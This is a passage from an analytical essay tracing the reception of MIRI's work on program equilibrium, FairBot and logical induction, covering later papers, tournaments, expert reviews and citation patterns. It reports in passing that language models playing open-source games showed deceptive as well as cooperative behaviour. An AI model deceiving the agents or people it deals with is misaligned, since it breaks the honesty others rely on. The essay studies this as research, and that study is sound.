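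The note calls these results reassuring about robustness, but nobody has precisely defined robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that when he and his co-authors presented a later paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had no formal concept of robustness. Nash equilibrium doesn't distinguish between a program that demands an exact copy and one that tolerates differences, since both can support cooperation.

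One could require a program's response to depend only on how its opponent behaves, not on how the opponent's code is written. However, two programs that each cooperate only with exact copies of themselves behave differently even if their code differs by a single space, because each cooperates with a different set of programs. Filan suggested starting from a class of programs that don't make such distinctions and judging other programs by how they treat that class. Oesterheld replied that he and his co-authors use roughly this kind of definition for simulation-based programs. It is also unclear how much deviation a robust program should forgive, for example how often it should defect against an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

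### Games with more than two players

In his 2018 paper, Oesterheld also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games. The resulting program plays an opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would. Because the program responds to only one move, this method does not work for strategies that depend on a longer history.

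The method also fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.9, every run starts an average of 1.8 new ones. After ten levels there are more than 350 runs on average, and the process may never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, prevents this growth but can leave the program without information it needs.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from either of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. Player 2 would gain 5 by taking, so the others need to impose a loss greater than 5 to deter it. Together they can impose a loss of 6 if player 1 transfers 3 from player 2 to player 3 and player 3 stops giving. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees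 it take, player 1 can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may be punishing player 3 for taking earlier.

In their solution, each program first computes which round of an imaginary repeated game it is in. Suppose all programs receive the same list of random numbers, which begins 0.52, 0.31, 0.04, and ε is 0.1. The third number is the first one below 0.1, so each program acts as if two rounds have already been played. It finds out what happened in those rounds by running all the programs on shortened lists. The list that starts at 0.04 simulates the first round, and the list that starts at 0.31 simulates the second. Every simulation starts closer to the end of the list, so the process must stop, and each program obtains the full history of the imaginary game.

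Many of the simulations are still duplicates. Running them all makes the average running time infinite when at least two programs have an ε below 1/2, even though the programs finish with probability 1. Storing and reusing each result makes the average running time polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

When these programs share random numbers, a full folk theorem holds. Players can reach any feasible set of payoffs that gives each of them more than the others could limit them to.

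Without shared random numbers, programs cannot achieve some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, they can enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4 and uses its random numbers to make the same choice in every simulated round. The other two pirates simulate it with their own random numbers, so each sees it defect with probability 3/4, independently of what the other sees and of what it actually does. Even if each hires a lawyer whenever he sees a defection, both hire one only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 then averages 10.75 pieces, and he also gets more than 10 if the others respond by defecting. Cooperation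 by all three is therefore not an equilibrium for programs of this kind.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, a wider class of simulation-based programs also can't achieve every payoff in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. These programs can achieve all of those payoffs if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with players who give or take. Punishments then add up, so the punishers don't need to act at the same moment.

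Even with only two players, the new programs support equilibria that the 2018 ones cannot. In one example, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then has $6 to divide and can return either $2 or $4. The new programs support an equilibrium in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 returns each amount about half the time. Oesterheld's earlier program cannot support any equilibrium in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 randomizes between the two amounts.

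*Game theory with simulation of other players* (2023), by Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies players who can simulate each other at a cost. According to the summary by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, simulation can bring about cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make players worse off by enabling new threats. In the game with $3, for example, Player 1 would gladly send the money to someone sure to return $4, and a cheap simulation could provide that assurance. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also proposed a joint simulation device, which simulates all the players. The programs with shared random numbers do the same job without a central device.

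These papers treat Löb's theorem as part of the history of the subject. Cooper and colleagues discuss FairBot, explain why they prefer another method, and base their theorems on an analogy with repeated games. Their stated aim is to model AI agents, smart contracts and transparent institutions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer are all at Carnegie Mellon, and Oesterheld has ties to AI safety, so this work isn't independent of that field either. It is still good evidence about proof by Löb's theorem, because they knew the method well and Oesterheld had used it in his own proofs.

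### Tournaments and language models

In tournaments, people have mostly used cruder methods than proof or simulation. Filan entered one where people wrote JavaScript programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rules limited the length of each program and disqualified any that ran for too long. Many programs simply searched the opponent's code for a phrase that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament, from about 2014, whose winner contained the words that other programs were looking for but defected anyway. In Filan's tournament, people could also submit up to three programs and bet on the winner, and he realised afterwards that he should have written two programs to help a third and bet on the third. Short programs and strict time limits leave little room for proof search, so these results do not show how FairBot would perform with more resources.

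Language models can also read an opponent's code and predict what it will do without running it or proving anything about it, though they may be wrong. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also describe interactions in which people write prompts and language models interpret them.

Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner presented *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Lin and colleagues, who were working on a similar idea, credit them with being the first to use language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Lin and colleagues report that the models could see each other's code, mainly in simple games with a table of payoffs, and showed both cooperative and deceptive behaviour. The models predict an opponent by reasoning in response to prompts rather than by searching for formal proofs.

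In machine learning, an agent that learns alongside others has to keep adapting as they change, and knowing their strategies directly would help. But when the strategies are neural networks, one network would have to interpret millions of another's parameters. Lin and colleagues therefore represent each strategy as a readable program.

In their experiments, one agent's program stays fixed while OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, reads it and writes a program for the other agent. The system runs the new program and uses the payoffs and any errors to revise the model's instructions. After several attempts, the agents swap roles. At the end, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

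They tested this on three games in which both agents always receive the same payoff, including the Climbing Game:

| | Other agent plays 0 | Other agent plays 1 | Other agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent plays 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome, with a total payoff of 22, is for both agents to play 0, but an agent that plays 0 loses 30 if the other plays 1. The agents settled on the best outcome immediately. They also immediately reached the maximum total of 6 in an easier game, and found the best outcome in the remaining game after one update.

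The fourth test was a foraging task on a five-by-five grid, where two agents had to stand next to a piece of food and load it together. Some runs came close to the best score observed, about 0.554, but the average score fluctuated and got worse in the later stages. The system kept the programs from the sixteenth step. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet stable, and results with such a small model are a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

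None of these games is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Climbing Game, neither agent gains by leaving the best outcome, so the agents need to coordinate but have no incentive to defect. For this game, o4-mini wrote programs that always play 0 and added a comment to each asking the other agent to do the same. The language model reads the other agent's code when it writes a program, but the programs themselves don't read each other's code during the game. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write a good reply to a program it has read, but not that two programs can cooperate by reading each other, as FairBots do.

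Lin and colleagues explain FairBot in their introduction to program equilibrium. In an appendix, they follow Barasz and colleagues in deriving FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem, then check that no other program does better against it. They consider programs that provably cooperate and programs that defect, but omit programs that cooperate without a proof that they do. The conclusion still holds, because FairBot would defect against these programs and they would earn the lowest payoff. In the main text, Lin and colleagues overstate the result by saying that the mechanism effectively establishes a folk theorem for program games. Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no general result about which payoffs players can reach.

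Lin and colleagues work at universities in China and Canada and at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. They state no AI-safety motive and list no affiliation with a safety organisation, so of these groups they are the most likely to be outside researchers. However, they only mention Löb's theorem, in an appendix, and neither the algorithm nor the experiments depend on it.

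## What expert reviewers and commentators said

Few outsiders have built on MIRI's results, and expert opinions of the papers may help explain why. People can admire a theorem without using it, so praise doesn't count as use. Criticism is somewhat more informative, since a specialist who sees nothing to do with a paper is unlikely to extend it. Most of the detailed opinions date from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI.

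### The papers under review

Open Philanthropy set out to review five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous eighteen months. It asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly to see whether further hires would be productive. It also wanted to limit conflicts of interest, because Paul Christiano, by then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had worked with MIRI on older papers. Christiano co-wrote the original papers on FairBot and reflective oracles, so they were unlikely to be chosen.

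The other advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The eight external reviewers were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) contains five external and four internal reviews. The external reviewers answered questions about each paper's novelty, correctness and clarity, and estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. They also judged how much the paper contributed to the theory of how to reason well without being able to work out every consequence of what one knows. Only the internal reviewers had to say whether the work would make AI safer, so the external reviews are the better guide to the mathematics.

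None of the three papers presents logical induction, reflective oracles or Löbian cooperation. Two of them, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", are precursors of logical induction. Soares explains that "Inductive Coherence" gives a method that respects logical relations between unproved sentences, while "Asymptotic Convergence" gives one that learns from frequencies, such as how often past digits of π were a 7. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to do both led to logical induction. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither paper was compelling by itself.

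The remaining paper, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, received the most favorable review. HOL is a formal logic used in software that checks proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar built a copy of HOL inside HOL, so that a program could trust a proof-checking successor, which could trust its own successor, and so on for any fixed number of generations. Each extra generation requires assuming that one more very large set exists. The external reviewer believed this was the first such system in a general-purpose logic, and guessed that only about twenty people in the world could have started on the project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the system on a self-updating program. The paper belonged to an established field, and Kumar was a major contributor to HOL, which may be why a specialist could see its value so easily.

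### Verdicts on "Inductive Coherence"

One external reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who was working on how people should make decisions with limited computing power, found the general subject very interesting but the paper much less so. The paper describes probabilities that improve with computing time and eventually settle, and requires them to behave well on certain series of sentences, such as one in which each sentence implies the next. The reviewer saw no reason why those series should matter to anyone making a decision, and noted that the algorithm's doubly exponential running time would make it hopelessly slow. The reviewer also suspected that no program could compute how close an early estimate was to its final value, so someone who had to decide soon would not know how far to trust it. The reviewer found it unclear whether the final probability of an independent sentence would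 mean anything useful, and how to take account of prior beliefs.

Logical induction partly answers the first objection, because a long list of good properties follows from a single condition about betting. The objections about speed and early estimates also apply to it, so a reader who wanted help with real decisions would probably have had similar complaints about the later paper.

The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but called the paper's importance largely subjective. This reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones did not. Soares accepted that the paper lacked them, and offered the axioms of Peano arithmetic as an example. Some earlier methods treat these infinitely many axioms as independent, like coin tosses, and so give probability zero to the axioms all being true together. Such methods cannot then reason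 from the axioms. On the algorithm's speed, he replied that existing theories of ideal prediction could not be computed at all, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress.

One of the advisers thought that studying a real system, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, would easily give stronger results. If AlphaGo can win from one position, it should also rate as winning an earlier position that leads there in one move. This resembles the requirement that probabilities respect implications, and one could study how well the program meets it as its search grows. Soares agreed that research on existing learning systems was worthwhile, but expected other researchers to do it without MIRI.

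### Verdicts on "Asymptotic Convergence"

"Asymptotic Convergence" is about a forecaster who may have to wait longer and longer to learn whether each forecast was right. The forecaster can consult a list of experts and wants to do as well as the best of them. This is impossible in general. For example, if the result of round n arrives only after eⁿ further rounds, the forecaster has seen only 13 results after a million rounds. The paper therefore assumes that one of the experts always makes the best possible forecast given what is known, and describes an algorithm whose forecasts eventually come to match that expert's in quality.

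An external reviewer who listed nine earlier works related to delayed feedback considered the impossibility result trivial, though new to the literature. The reviewer also found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. The proof adds up a series of gains and losses and treats it as a fair game, in which the expected gain at each step is zero given the past. But the length of the series depended on later results, so the record of one step might reveal something about the future. The proof also applied an inequality about a fixed number to a random quantity, for which it may not hold. For example, a gambler tossing a fair coin may have only a 1% chance of winning at least $100, but is certain to win at least as much as they actually win.

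The reviewer concluded that the proof as written did not establish the theorem, but suspected that it could be repaired with considerable effort. In his reply, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" but did not mention the misuse of the inequality. Jessica Taylor posted a note confirming that each step depended only on earlier observations, and MIRI added the clarification to the paper. The reviewer found these gaps by reading closely, but did so at a funder's request, so the correction does not show spontaneous interest in the result.

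The same reviewer asked why the paper left out the simplest known method, which averages the experts' forecasts and gives less weight to those with worse records. Soares answered with an example from the paper. Suppose one coin toss determines all the results in a batch of rounds, the forecaster learns those results only when the batch ends, and each batch is much longer than the last. The right forecast for a new batch is a 50% chance of heads. But after a long batch of heads, the expert who always predicts heads has the best record, so the weighted average puts the chance of heads close to 100%.

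The reviewer objected more fundamentally that the algorithm used infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power to address a problem caused by limited computing power. The reviewer called this "rather intriguing if not self-defeating". Soares saw MIRI as starting from ideal reasoners and working towards practical ones. Theorists often work this way, but the approach offers little to a reader who wants a practical algorithm.

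The paper's other external reviewer was harsher, saying it added very little to existing knowledge and that any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The specialist in delayed feedback had estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps two months for a correct write-up. Soares agreed with nearly all of the harsher review. One of the advisers thought the assumption of an ideal expert removed the real difficulty, since it implies that anything that forecasts short computations well will also forecast long ones.

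### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews, Soares wrote down how likely external reviewers were to call each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column describes their comments.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Both unimpressed |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both negative, with doubts about the proofs |
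| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" (an unfinished draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, not published |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | – | – | 40% or more | Not reviewed |

Soares correctly predicted that the two papers on logical uncertainty would get a cool reception, and that reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" would complain that it ignored standard simplifications. But he had given the HOL paper only a 10% chance of the favourable verdict it received, and had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. The specialist did not call it incorrect, but did not accept the proof either. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as mostly in line with Soares's predictions, which it said he had made with low confidence.

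Soares had listed the grain of truth paper among MIRI's five best results, counting the two papers on logical uncertainty as one. He thought reviewers would find it a fair bit more impressive than the HOL paper. The grain of truth paper was the only one on his list that solved a problem game theorists had posed. Open Philanthropy did not include it in the 2016 reviews, so they give no direct evidence of how economists or game theorists would judge MIRI's work on games.

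Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews are weak evidence about the depth of the ideas but better evidence about uptake, because most researchers who come across a paper never discuss it at length with its authors.

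### The 2017 review of logical induction

No external reviewer had assessed logical induction in 2016. MIRI had not written up the result and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation and wrote reviews. Their reviews are not among those published. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

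After the paper came out, a machine learning researcher gave it a very positive review. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the machine learning community. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

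The review was one of two main reasons for increasing the grant sooner than planned. The other was that Open Philanthropy had made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy said it would not generally make a comparable grant because of one such review, and that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. The review had mainly strengthened the case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable.

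This is the strongest known endorsement of logical induction by an expert, but it is little evidence of the theorem's appeal outside AI safety, because the researcher cared about AI safety and was advising a funder that hoped to reduce the risks of AI. Without the text of the review, it is also unclear whether the researcher was praising the mathematics or its possible use in making AI safe.

### Aaronson's post and Leifer's objection

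Soares had predicted that someone like Scott Aaronson, a leading researcher in computational complexity, would be at least a little excited by the two precursor papers if he saw them together. A few months later, Aaronson (2016) wrote a paragraph about logical induction in *Stuff That's Happened*, a news round-up on his blog. He said that readers had often asked him how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and he hoped that the "sophisticated paper" would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists and economists. Only four of the first forty comments on the post were about the paper, while many of the others were about the American presidential election.

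The physicist Matt Leifer objected that the paper solves a pseudo-problem. In the usual Dutch book argument, rational people must refuse every bet that is certain to lose. Leifer requires only that they refuse bets they believe are certain to lose, so a mathematician who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can bet on it without being irrational, even if it follows from the axioms.

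He admitted that this weakens probability theory. For example, the probability that a car is red or green need not equal the probability of red plus the probability of green unless the person believes that a car cannot be both. Leifer welcomed this because the next car might be red with green stripes. He thought the rules of logic should bind people only as far as they accept them.

Leifer still saw some value in the paper. Bayesians who regard probability as personal opinion already have a theorem about when people should learn from experience. If someone thinks the order of a series of observations doesn't matter, their forecasts will come to follow the observed frequencies. Leifer saw logical induction as a mathematical counterpart that describes beliefs that would lead someone to reason inductively about mathematical statements, but he denied that every rational person must have such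 beliefs.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an author of the paper, replied that Leifer's rule resembled the one Hacking had proposed in 1967, and repeated Eells's criticism that such a rule is too weak. It penalises people only for contradicting what they already know, so they have no incentive to find out more. Someone could give a probability of 50% to every multiplication they had not worked out, such as 123 × 457 = 56,211, without breaking Leifer's rule. They would keep losing money to anyone with a calculator, which is a failure under the logical induction criterion. Benson-Tilsen also argued that mathematics has an objective standard for judging beliefs, because statements are provable or refutable whatever anyone thinks. He conceded that logical induction did not seem especially Bayesian.

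Benson-Tilsen's reply identifies a real problem, different from the one Leifer had dismissed. Even if rational people can be unsure of theorems, they still need a way to tell good guesses about them from bad ones. But someone who thinks probability theory should only keep a person's opinions consistent may not want a standard for judging guesses, and would then have little reason to use logical induction.

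Another commenter, Corey, told Leifer that people study probabilities of logical statements to make AI provably safe. Benson-Tilsen's defence didn't mention safety. A commenter called gentzen praised the paper's scholarship and its treatment of Gödel's theorem, and then read Frank Ramsey's work on probability, which the paper cites.

### Analogies between theorems

The longest discussion by mathematicians followed Qiaochu Yuan's article on The n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics and philosophy. The philosopher David Corfield had written about degrees of belief in mathematics since at least 2003, and gave an example of how they change. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. They then learn that the formula also gives the right area for a flat ring. If the chance that the formula is wrong but still passes this test is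 10%, Bayes' rule gives

new confidence = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%.

Only a person with logical uncertainty could learn anything from such a test.

Corfield was most interested in analogy, and doubted that logical induction had much to offer there. Leonhard Euler, for instance, found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … by treating the function (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial and factorising it. Nobody could justify this step until Karl Weierstrass proved a general theorem about such factorisations in the nineteenth century. Corfield wanted to know what had made Euler trust the analogy between the function and a polynomial.

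The mathematician Mike Shulman, who said he had not read how the algorithm works, asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Benson-Tilsen answered that in one sense it could. Suppose one fast program lists statements about knots and another lists statements about numbers. Each statement is hard to settle, but the nth statements on the two lists are usually both true or both false. In the long run, a logical inductor assigns nearly the same probability to both statements in each pair, except where assigning different probabilities makes its forecasts more accurate.

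Shulman found this interesting "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies consist of two lists of statements that correspond one to one. Benson-Tilsen agreed and suggested a broader sense. If mathematicians repeatedly make accurate guesses by some mental procedure, a fast program could presumably carry it out. A trader could then use the program to place bets, and the market's prices would have to become at least as accurate as the guesses. This follows from the criterion if such a program exists, but it would not explain Euler's confidence any better. His factorisation was also a single leap, and the criterion guarantees nothing about any single sentence at a given time.

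Yuan thought that how people actually use analogies was probably a question for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. Corfield was interested in actual mathematicians, so logical induction would give a philosopher of mathematics with his concerns only part of what they wanted.

Two well-known mathematicians, Terence Tao and John Baez, joined the discussion but did not assess the result. Tao pointed to the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal for modelling logical uncertainty within complexity theory, though he noted that it did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had also mentioned Barak's approach, and an external reviewer had recommended related work. Baez suggested looking at economists' work on bounded rationality, the study of how people make decisions when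 thinking takes time and effort. Soares asked him which directions he would like to see and listed the papers on FairBot, bounded proofs and the grain of truth problem as work on game theory for such agents, but nobody replied.

### Ties to MIRI

One critic complained in 2016 that the bloggers who wrote about logical induction were former MIRI staff or already under its influence. This is largely true of Yuan, who was an unpaid intern at MIRI in 2013, attended three of its early research workshops, and occasionally tutored its staff for pay. Aaronson was on good terms with MIRI but, as far as Soares knew, had never worked with it. Leifer, Corfield and Shulman have no evident ties to MIRI. Leifer was critical, Corfield expected little from the paper on the subject he cared about most, and Shulman was cautiously interested.

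Similarly, among Open Philanthropy's advisers, Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic about its work. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the problems more deeply, having thought about them the longest. Dewey had also worked with MIRI and studied its agenda at length, but he was one of the three people whose views the sceptical grant report mainly expressed.

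Experts also did not reliably predict what others would do with the work. The harsher reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" did not believe its methods would lead to significant future research, but had no way of knowing that MIRI's researchers had already found logical induction with its help. Yuan hoped that logical induction would help explain the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians make about conjectures. When ARC later studied such arguments, it chose a different approach. Aaronson hoped that logicians and economists would take an interest, but there is little evidence of this so far, since the two known papers that adapt logical induction came mainly from computer scientists.

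## Where the papers appeared and who cites them

Aaronson hoped that economists and logicians would notice logical induction. Whether they did depended partly on where it appeared, because researchers mostly follow the journals and conferences of their own field. MIRI did not treat publication as its main aim. In 2016 its staff argued that a nonprofit had no reason to recreate academia's pressure to publish, although they planned to publish more results at leading conferences.

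### The publication record

MIRI's results appeared mainly at conferences. The only journal article is Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), the final version of his work on proofs of limited length. Critch posted the first draft in February 2016 and the fifth that August, and the article was published online in April 2019.

| Paper | Authors | Where it appeared | Date |
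|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction, full version | Garrabrant and colleagues | Preprint | 2016 |
| Logical induction, short version | Garrabrant and colleagues | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), 15 pages | 2017 |
| Reflective oracles | Fallenstein and colleagues | Logic, Rationality, and Interaction (LORI), 5 pages | 2015 |
| The grain of truth problem | Leike and colleagues | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) | 2016 |
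| Cooperation by Löb's theorem | LaVictoire and colleagues | Workshop at the AAAI conference | 2014 |
| Löb's theorem for bounded proofs | Critch | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* | 2019 |

In 2016 MIRI said it was submitting the full version of *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, to journals. No journal version is known. In July 2025 DBLP, a computer science bibliography, listed the full version as a preprint, but a journal version could still exist because DBLP lists journal articles separately. Most of the proofs are too long for a 15-page conference paper. If no journal has published the full version, the long list of properties that makes up the main argument for the criterion has never been through journal refereeing.

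The paper on reflective oracles appeared at LORI, a workshop in Taipei that also drew logicians and philosophers. It was shorter than the extended version that Fallenstein and colleagues had posted ten weeks earlier, listed under artificial intelligence and game theory. "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem", the AAAI paper, has the same six authors as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, in a different order. It appeared at a workshop on agents that have to deal with each other without prior coordination, the situation FairBot is designed for.

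This is a respectable record for a small group by the standards of computer science. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as the final publication, and UAI is a well-known conference. But economists give much more weight to journals, and none of these papers appeared in a journal of economics or game theory. Most of the earlier work on programs that read each other's code appeared in such journals. Howard published in *Theory and Decision*, Tennenholtz in *Games and Economic Behavior*, and van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge in the *International Journal of Game Theory*. Oesterheld published his paper on cooperation by simulation in *Theory and Decision* too, thirty years after Howard. MIRI came closest to this readership at TARK, where Fortnow had presented his theorem about program equilibria.

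The mismatch is clearest for the grain of truth problem. Economists posed the problem, but the paper that solved it appeared at a conference on artificial intelligence. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied risks from advanced AI, announced that the paper resolved "a longstanding open problem in game theory". Few economists would have seen the proceedings or the announcement.

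The papers also cite different literatures. Ten of the twelve works that Tennenholtz cites have legible titles in the MaRDI portal, a German database of mathematical research. Five of these ten are about limited memory, computation or communication, as in "Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma", so a game theorist could see at once which line of research the paper belonged to. Of the eleven references in Critch's journal article, seven are about logic, proof length or ways of coding formulas as numbers. Two are about game theory, and the other two are the preprint and workshop versions of the FairBot paper. These are the right references for proving a bounded form of Löb's theorem, and logicians were the right referees for it, but a game theorist following familiar citations would be less likely to find the article.

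### Who cites Tennenholtz

Tennenholtz's paper is a useful baseline for judging how often the work on FairBot is cited, because both are about cooperation between programs. Van der Hoek and colleagues ranked Tennenholtz's concept among the cleverest ideas game theory had taken from computer science, and thought it could be widely useful. But a copy of the MaRDI portal from April 2026 lists only 20 works that cite the paper, or about one a year. A low count in such a database is therefore normal for the subject.

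Seven of the 20 titles, including "Commitment in first-price auctions" and "A folk theorem for competing mechanisms", are about commitments, mediators, codes of conduct or competing mechanisms. (A mechanism is a set of rules, such as those of an auction, that turns people's choices into an outcome.) Three others are about limited reasoning or ability, including one on congestion games, in which players slow each other down by using the same roads or servers. "Game theory with translucent players" and "Perfect prediction in normal form" are about players who can partly or wholly foresee each other's choices.

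Three of the 20 have an author with known ties to AI safety:

- Critch's article on bounded proofs
- Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*
- *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer

Most of the others look like ordinary economics or theoretical computer science, although a title cannot rule out a connection.

At least four of the works develop program equilibrium or something very close to it. Two are by Critch and Oesterheld. The other two, the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues and the paper by van der Hoek and colleagues, have no apparent connection with AI safety. The theory of bounded inductive rationality is about learners who don't read each other's code, so it probably mentions the work it cites without extending it. For most of the remaining works, the title gives too little information to tell whether they extend the cited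 work or only mention it.

### Who cites MIRI's results

The MaRDI portal doesn't allow the same exercise for logical induction, because its entry for Garrabrant and colleagues' short version has no list of citing works. The entry is dated December 2021, four years after the conference. Copies of another index's figures from 2026 put the number of works citing the full version between 35 and 39 and mark one citation as influential. These figures are unconfirmed and come without a list of the works, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

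One can instead classify the later works already described, together with one further paper about checking mathematical proofs. Eight of them discuss logical induction:

- the theory of bounded inductive rationality
- the Warwick betting market
- ARC's two papers on heuristic estimators
- ARCHES
- *Math for AI safety*
- Kusum's paper on prediction
- the paper about checking proofs

Four papers use reflective oracles: those by Leike and colleagues, Wyeth and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues, and Kusum. Six works discuss Löbian cooperation: Critch's work on bounded proofs, his later paper with Dennis and Russell, Oesterheld's 2018 paper and 2022 note, and the papers by Cooper and colleagues and Lin and colleagues. Kusum's paper is listed under two results, so the 17 works make 18 entries.

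In the table below, a work has ties to AI safety if at least one author does or if it states a safety motive. Extensions include works that adapt a criterion or the structure of a proof.

| Use and ties | Logical induction | Reflective oracles | Löbian cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension, with ties | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Extension, no known ties | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mention, with ties | 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
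| Mention, no known ties | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 18 entries have ties to AI safety, compared with three of the 20 works citing Tennenholtz. The only extension without known ties is the Warwick betting market, though it cites an alignment report and a LessWrong post. One author's ties are enough for a paper to count as tied, which is a harsh rule for Meulemans and colleagues, whose lead authors have no evident connection with MIRI. Counting their paper as untied would give two such extensions instead of one.

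The portal lists every work that one database records as citing a paper, whereas the 17 works came from searches for later uses of MIRI's results, which tend to find extensions and miss passing citations. If the unconfirmed count for logical induction is about right, the sample of 17 contains less than a quarter of the works that cite it. Most of the rest could be mentions by outsiders, in which case the proportion with ties to AI safety could be quite low. The figures for extensions are more reliable because the searches were designed to find them, but fields the searches covered poorly could contain a few more.

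Tennenholtz's paper also came out when AI safety was a tiny field, so most people who cited it in its first ten years could not have had ties of this kind. MIRI's papers appeared as the field was growing, and some people who might once have studied program equilibrium as ordinary computer scientists now do so at institutes concerned with AI risk. Other papers from TARK 2017, LORI 2015 and UAI 2016 would be a better baseline, because they are the same age and had similar audiences.

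### A citation by mathematicians and an economist

The paper about checking proofs is *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021). Carré works in the economics department at Université Paris-Dauphine, and Gabriel and Clément Hongler work in the mathematics institute at EPFL in Lausanne. They resemble the readers Aaronson had in mind. Their subject is close to logical uncertainty because mathematicians rarely write out a proof in full formal detail, so a reader has to judge whether someone could.

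Carré and colleagues propose a system called SPRIG, in which people stake money on whether a proof is correct. An author posts a proof as a short list of formal claims. Anyone who doubts a step can ask for more detail, and the author must break that step into smaller ones. If the dispute continues, it eventually reaches steps so small that a computer can check them. Fees, stakes and bounties are meant to make it costly to publish a faulty proof or to demand trivial details. The rules can run automatically on a blockchain, without a journal editor to settle disagreements.

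Carré and colleagues mention logical induction in their paper's survey of economic ideas. They describe the criterion as "essentially a no-arbitrage condition", meaning that no one can make money from the prices without risk. This is a fair summary for economists, although the criterion is weaker.

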